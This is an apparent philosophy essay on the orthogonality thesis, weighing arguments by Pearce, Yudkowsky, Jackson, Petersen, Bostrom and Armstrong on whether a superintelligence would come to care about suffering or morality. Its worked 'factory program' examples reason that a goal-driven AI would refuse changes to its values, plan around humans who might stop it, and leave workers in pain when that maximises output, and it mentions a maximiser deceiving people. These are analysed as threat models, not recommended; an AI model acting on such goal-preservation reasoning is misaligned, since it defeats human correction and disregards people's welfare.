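Pearce and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2013 in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a guide that Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author called crazy88 wrote for the LessWrong forum. Their example was a paperclip maximiser, a machine that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Yudkowsky stressed that this machine takes no pleasure in paperclips. It needs an accurate model of what its actions will cause, but it doesn't need feelings.

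Pearce asked how such a machine could discover pleasure and pain without changing its goal. He said that superior intelligence involves being ready to re-examine one's basic assumptions when the evidence is surprising, and he could think of no distinction more fundamental than the one between conscious and unconscious things. In his view, anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it.

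Yudkowsky replied that the machine could have a complete predictive model of a suffering mind. It could predict how much Pearce wants to be happy, and why he writes papers about how hard happiness is to describe. It would have nothing left to discover. It also wouldn't have to share the desires it modelled, just as Yudkowsky could understand a paperclip maximiser without wanting to make paperclips.

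He also explained why this seems wrong to many people. On his account, happiness feels compelling because the feeling contains the brain's instruction to seek more of it. When people imagine a machine that understands happiness, they imagine it having the feeling and so receiving the instruction. A machine that only represented the instruction would not have to obey it.

Another participant objected that a perfect model of a suffering mind would itself suffer, so part of the machine would know what suffering is like. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely, but not inevitable, because a model can take shortcuts. If a very long calculation always ends in zero, a program can predict the result by printing zero without doing the calculation. Even if part of the machine suffered, that part wouldn't control the machine's actions.

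A participant called wedrifid doubted that the machine would usually try to understand pleasure and pain, because it would do better to design faster rockets and collect more material for paperclips. Likewise, an engineer who designs microchips could probably learn about cubist painting if paid to, but otherwise it would distract her. Wedrifid allowed for exceptions, such as a machine on a planet full of humans who might stop it.

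Pearce compared the paperclip maximiser to someone building a perpetual motion machine who "could" understand the second law of thermodynamics but doesn't. If he understood the law, he would stop, because he would see that his project will fail. But learning about agony doesn't show the paperclip maximiser that its plan will produce fewer paperclips.

Pearce ultimately answered that a machine ignorant of such a basic feature of nature isn't superintelligent. He compared it to a heroin addict interested only in the next supply.

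By this point, Yudkowsky and Pearce were using "understanding" and "intelligence" differently. Yudkowsky takes understanding a mind to mean being able to predict it, and intelligence to mean skill at achieving goals. Pearce thinks that understanding a mind includes knowing what it is like to have it, and that a superintelligence must have this knowledge. Both could accept that a machine might predict people accurately, feel nothing and turn them into paperclips, but only Yudkowsky would call it superintelligent.

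Even if everyone agreed on what the words mean, they would still disagree about whether a machine could predict people well enough without having experiences, and whether having them would change what it wants.

### What Mary learns

The first disagreement relates to a thought experiment in the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white screen, including what happens in people's brains when they see a ripe tomato and why they call it red. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time.

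Jackson's knowledge argument is that Mary already knows all the physical facts but learns what it is like to see red when she first sees it, so the physical facts can't be all the facts. If the argument is sound, Yudkowsky's machine could know everything physical about a suffering mind and still not know all the facts about it.

Daniel Dennett answered Jackson by denying that Mary would learn anything. He argued that people think she would because they underestimate what it would mean to know every physical fact. David Lewis thought she would gain abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but would not learn a new fact. Others hold that she comes to know an old fact in a new way, much as someone who knows that the morning star is a planet might later learn that the evening star is a planet, without realising that they are the same one. Jackson eventually rejected his own conclusion.

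The machine's reasons for learning don't depend on who is right about consciousness. Before Mary leaves her room, she can predict what she will say when she sees the tomato, because her words have physical causes. The machine could likewise predict when people will scream and what poems they will write about grief.

In 1982, Jackson thought that the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. If so, they can't affect the number of paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser has no instrumental reason to learn about them. If they do have effects, as Pearce believes, the machine can study those effects without having the experiences, just as physicists can predict what an electric charge will do without knowing what, if anything, it is like to be one.

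The gearbox factory program can use people's reports in the same way. Suppose that 30% of workers who say their backs hurt leave within a month, compared with 5% of other workers, and that a better chair would remove the difference. If replacing a worker uses resources worth 40 gearboxes, the chair saves 0.25 × 40 = 10 gearboxes on average, so the program should provide the chair if it uses resources worth 6. If replacing a worker used only 20, the chair would save 5, and the program should leave the worker in pain. Either way, the program can decide by predicting what workers in pain will do, without knowing what the pain feels like.

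### When feeling might be a shortcut

Pearce's best reply is that real machines, unlike Mary, can't know or calculate everything. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he accepts that simple regularities are enough to predict that a man will walk to the bus stop again today, but he argues that predicting people by calculating what their atoms will do would take longer than the age of the universe. To surpass people in every important field, a machine would also have to understand how they think and talk about consciousness. Some people spend their careers studying it, and he asks what a machine without feelings would think they were doing.

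A machine can predict some human behavior without simulating atoms or having feelings. The factory program predicted resignations from what workers said, without a theory of consciousness. A more capable machine could model beliefs, desires and pain by their causes and effects in a person's mind, as Yudkowsky suggested. But people often predict one another by imagining themselves in each other's place, and nobody knows whether this is the most efficient method for every kind of mind. If it is, a machine might have an instrumental reason to acquire feelings.

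But if the third step of Pearce's argument is true, a machine that knew this would also have a reason not to acquire them. Suppose the factory program expects to deliver 40,000 gearboxes this year. Being able to feel pain would improve its predictions about workers and raise its output to 40,500. But there is a 10% chance that feeling pain would make it care so much about the workers that it cut their hours and delivered only 30,000. Its expected output would be 0.9 × 40,500 + 0.1 × 30,000 = 39,450, so it should decline, given its present goal. It should accept only if the chance of such a change is below about 4.8%.

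The program would be in much the same position as the woman who was better off not reading the medical report, because what it learned would change what its later self chose. It might still acquire feelings by accident, or because it didn't foresee their effect. Pearce's conclusion is therefore more plausible for a machine that comes to experience suffering in one of these ways than for one that understands the argument and plans ahead.

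Pearce also argues that digital computers can't have unified conscious minds. He suggests that the unity of experience depends on quantum effects in the brain, though he calls any such explanation controversial. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that heat would destroy these effects within about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

If Pearce is right about computers, the four-step argument no longer gives us reason to expect a digital machine to be safe. The machine could be told that its knowledge had a gap and want to close it, but it could never learn what suffering is like, so that knowledge could never make it less ruthless. Pearce could still deny that the machine was superintelligent, and he warns against underestimating the danger from machines that feel nothing.

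### Wisdom and the science of mind

Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly all fields, including science, wisdom and social skills, and left open whether it would be conscious. Vinding makes a related objection in *Consciousness*, arguing that an unconscious entity couldn't meet this definition.

He argues that wisdom includes the ability to judge ethical questions, such as whether reducing extreme suffering matters more than making happy people happier. Someone who doesn't know what suffering is like can't make an informed judgment about this. Similarly, part of the science of mind is having an experience and accurately reporting what it is like, which an unconscious entity can't do because it has no experiences.

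The point about science is correct but limited, because an unconscious machine could still do much of the scientific work. A researcher who has never taken a drug can give it to volunteers, record what they say, compare their brain scans and predict how the next volunteer will describe the experience. The machine could do the same with human volunteers. It would depend on them for observations, but it might explain those observations better than anyone else.

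Wisdom is harder to assess because people disagree about what a good answer would be. Vinding may be right that an unconscious machine would not understand what it said about suffering. At most, this shows that the machine would fall short of Bostrom's definition in some fields. It could still surpass everyone at engineering, strategy and persuasion, and Vinding gives no reason to think it would want to become wise.

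### Whether knowing what suffering is like is enough

Pearce holds that a machine that came to know what suffering is like couldn't be indifferent to it, because being disturbing is part of what agony is. When another participant mentioned people who seek out pain, Pearce answered that pain in certain settings releases the body's own opioids, and that masochists wouldn't enjoy it if a drug blocked those opioids. He added that nobody enjoys uncontrollable panic.

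Even if that is true of all suffering, it shows only that an agent will want its own suffering to stop. The agent could achieve that by switching off the part of itself that suffers. Someone who has had kidney stones knows how much they hurt but might still be glad to hear that an enemy has them, and a torturer can use the same knowledge to do more harm.

Participants in the exchange gave psychopaths as an example of people who understand what others feel well enough to manipulate them but don't care about them. Pearce replied that psychopaths do have a cognitive deficit. He argued that everyone seems to themselves to be at the centre of the world, and that most people partly recognise this as an illusion of perspective but psychopaths don't. In his view, a full-spectrum superintelligence would see through the illusion completely and weigh every point of view impartially.

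However, a psychopath can know that other people have their own points of view and that no one is the centre of the universe, yet give their suffering no weight when deciding what to do. To call this a mistake, Pearce needs the further principle that equally strong feelings deserve equal weight whoever has them. That principle may be correct, but it is a moral one, and it doesn't follow just from knowing what suffering is like.

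Pearce also made a point that counts against his own argument. Yudkowsky had connected happiness with motivation, and Pearce answered that each can occur without the other. Heroin is said to produce bliss without desire, and changes to the brain's dopamine system can produce desire without pleasure. If so, an agent could know what bliss is like without wanting to create more of it. Pearce could reply that agony is different, but he would need to explain why.

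An agent might also care about suffering without caring enough to change course. One participant imagined a machine that felt pleasure and pain but valued paperclips a million times more. If it valued one paperclip as much as preventing a million hours of agony, it would prevent agony when that didn't affect production, but it would accept nearly a million hours of agony to gain one paperclip. The third step is then true, since the machine cares about suffering, but the fourth step doesn't follow.

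### Discovering moral facts by reasoning

Moral realism here means the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it is true, a superintelligence might work out that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and stop. It wouldn't need feelings to do this if it could discover moral facts by reasoning.

One contributor to an online effective altruism forum defends this idea by comparing moral truths with other truths that nobody discovers by experiment. A machine able to take over the world would have to understand calculus, and would know that no bachelor is married. If it can discover these truths, the contributor argues, it should be able to discover moral ones. People can easily imagine a brilliant machine that never questions the value of paperclips, but they can also imagine one that rejects the theory of evolution, and they would still expect a machine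 with good general reasoning to accept evolution.

The comparison leaves out why the machine needs mathematics. If it thinks that 10 centimetres of wire will make three paperclips that each take 4 centimetres, it will run out of wire, so its goal gives it a reason to find the error. A mistaken belief about right and wrong need not affect how many paperclips it makes. The machine does have a reason to learn which actions people think are wrong, since they may try to stop it. But if 90% of a town will protest against a night shift, it can plan for the protest without deciding whether the protesters are right.

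Another difference, according to a reply beneath the post, is that false mathematics eventually leads to contradictions, while a false moral view may be perfectly consistent. The reply compares possible beliefs to a huge spider's web with many centres, each a coherent set of beliefs. Reasoning moves a thinker towards the nearest centre, which may not be the true one. The contributor answered that reasoning can also let a thinker grasp deep truths that its existing beliefs didn't imply. Whether reasoning can do this is one of the main disputes about moral knowledge, and the machine's skill at other tasks doesn't settle it.

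The contributor's main example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday, although he knows that Tuesday is only a name and that pain feels just as bad on that day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. The contributor agrees and expects a superintelligence to see through a desire for paperclips, just as a fully rational person would see through the man's preference.

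But the man isn't mistaken about any ordinary fact, and he may be excellent at getting what he wants. Someone who says that a very intelligent agent couldn't have his preference is assuming that intelligence includes the kind of rationality Parfit thought the man lacked, which is the point in dispute.

The contributor is less certain than this summary may suggest. He thinks moral realism is about 85% likely to be true, and that it is about as likely as not that intelligence and goals can vary independently. He also argues that if realism is false, nothing matters, so people can partly discount that possibility. Even if he is right, that would affect only how bad it would be if the machine killed everyone, not how likely it is to do so.

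### Goals that need interpreting

Another argument starts from the agent's own goal and doesn't require it to discover independent moral facts. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even the goal "maximise paperclips" is unclear. The machine has to decide whether staples count, and whether paperclips count if they are 20 nanometres long, snap when used, or have no paper left to clip. Designers can't settle every such question beforehand, so the machine will have to work out its final goal as it goes along.

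Petersen argues that a machine can use overall coherence as its standard for changing its final goal. It looks for an interpretation of the goal that fits its beliefs, its other aims and the available ways of achieving them. Without some standard, the change would be arbitrary, and the machine wouldn't have learned anything. But if the machine changes its final goal because the goal fails to meet a standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. Petersen's answer is that coherence guides the machine's reasoning without being one of its goals.

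He then argues that coherence requires an agent to take other agents' goals into account. His first example is Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her later self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves instead.

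For software, the line between a future self and someone else is blurred, because a program can copy itself, merge with other programs or build a successor that carries on its work. Petersen argues that the machine will see itself as part of a chain of agents with connected goals that goes back to its human designers. Their reasons for wanting paperclips will help it work out what its goal is, so it will aim for useful paperclips. The designers' goals are in turn connected to other people's, and Petersen thinks that reconciling everyone's goals is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

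His argument is strongest as an account of how a machine might interpret an unclear instruction. Suppose the factory program has to decide whether a gearbox without a casing counts as a gearbox. Its designers wanted to sell gearboxes that work, so it can infer that the casing matters. But their wish for quiet nights is irrelevant to what a gearbox is. The program can use people's intentions as evidence about its own goal without adopting their other goals.

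The backward step is also doubtful. Grown children can understand exactly what their parents hoped for and still want something else. Coherence alone doesn't make an agent kind, either. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He doesn't assign probabilities to the six main steps of his argument, but if they were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%. He also admits that if designers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing to interpret, and then "we would still be in serious trouble".

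In 2026, a contributor to an online forum proposed a narrower claim, that some goals name a property an agent has to investigate before it can know what would achieve the goal. For example, an AI told to maximise humanity's long-term productivity might at first favour forced labour, but after learning more about what "productivity for humanity" involves, it might find that it has to respect people's freedom. It would keep the goal it was given and change only its beliefs about what that goal requires.

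This extends the ordinary argument for seeking knowledge, but it works only if the agent really has the goal that the words describe. An agent that wants to collect gold has a reason to learn how gold differs from fool's gold. But an agent trained to raise a productivity score may want a higher score rather than higher productivity, just as the factory program might want a high reading on its counter. The investigation could also find that forced labour raises productivity as the goal defines it, which would be an unwelcome result.

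The proposal includes testing whether more intelligent systems reach the same ethical conclusions about such goals even when their training data contain no moral information. This test would be hard to run on language models because most of what people write contains moral judgements. Even if the systems agreed, their conclusions might not affect what they did.

### From knowing to caring

Suppose a superintelligence correctly concludes that turning people into paperclips is wrong. David Hume held that a belief can't move anyone to act without some desire. On his view, the machine could add this conclusion to its world model and still turn people into paperclips, just as someone with no interest in chess can know the best move and not play it.

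Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals could vary independently even if Hume was wrong that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. An agent's other desires might override the motivation its moral beliefs gave it. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring any beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or its mind might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires. Even if everyone who fully understands a moral fact is moved by it, an agent could be excellent at prediction and planning but lack some faculty needed for full understanding.

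This last possibility is close to what Pearce says about an unfeeling machine. Pearce could call a machine ignorant and Bostrom could call it superintelligent, while both expect it to do the same things. Bostrom prefers the narrower sense of "intelligence" because he wants to know how a system will behave, whether or not that behaviour is fully rational.

The contributor who compared morality with mathematics doubts that an overriding desire would protect a bad goal from revision. He points out that developers train AI systems rather than writing values into them, and that people can overcome strong instincts by reflecting on them. But training can also produce strong desires, including unintended ones. People who overcome an instinct usually have another motive for doing so, such as wanting to be fair, and a machine might have no such motive.

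In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a more limited claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal. He excludes goals too complex for the agent to use and goals about the agent's own intelligence. One of his arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the results of possible actions. Anyone who had an oracle could connect it to a less intelligent agent with any goal. The agent would ask about each possible plan and choose the one that served its goal best, so the combined system would be a superintelligence with that goal.

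Suppose the factory program queries an oracle about two plans. Running the machines all night would produce 42,000 gearboxes and make the neighbours miserable, while stopping at ten would produce 40,000 and let them sleep. The oracle could describe the neighbours' misery perfectly, and even state correctly that causing it would be wrong. The program would still choose the first plan, because only the number of gearboxes affects its choice.

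Pearce could answer that a system able to predict people that well would have to feel what they feel, and would refuse to help. But he would again be relying on the disputed second and third steps of his argument, and he would have to accept that nobody could build an oracle that simply answered such questions, even though every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions.

Armstrong also asks why all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. Designers who didn't want this would try to prevent it, and so would a self-improving AI, because changing its goal would usually defeat its current one. For all superintelligences to converge, these efforts would have to fail every time, even when the danger was known. Armstrong suggests that the idea sounds plausible when people talk about "rational beings" and a shared morality, but ridiculous when they talk about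 very efficient algorithms that all end up doing the same task.

That reasoning is strong evidence against the view that intelligence guarantees moral behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the systems people will actually build, and Armstrong does not claim to have proved his thesis for those. An agent with a given goal may be possible but unlikely to result from any realistic training process. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly accepts that a paperclip maximiser that has mastered moral philosophy to deceive people might never use what it has learned to question its own goal, but he denies that this is obvious.

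The contributor also argues that GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, could discuss morality as coherently as other subjects. This is some evidence that general training teaches a system what people think is right, but not that the system discovered moral facts for itself or will act on them, since a model can learn from its training data both what people call wrong and when they expect it to say so. A better test would be to give a system a goal it could achieve only by doing something it had judged to be wrong, without training it on how to resolve such conflicts, and see whether it pursued the goal anyway.
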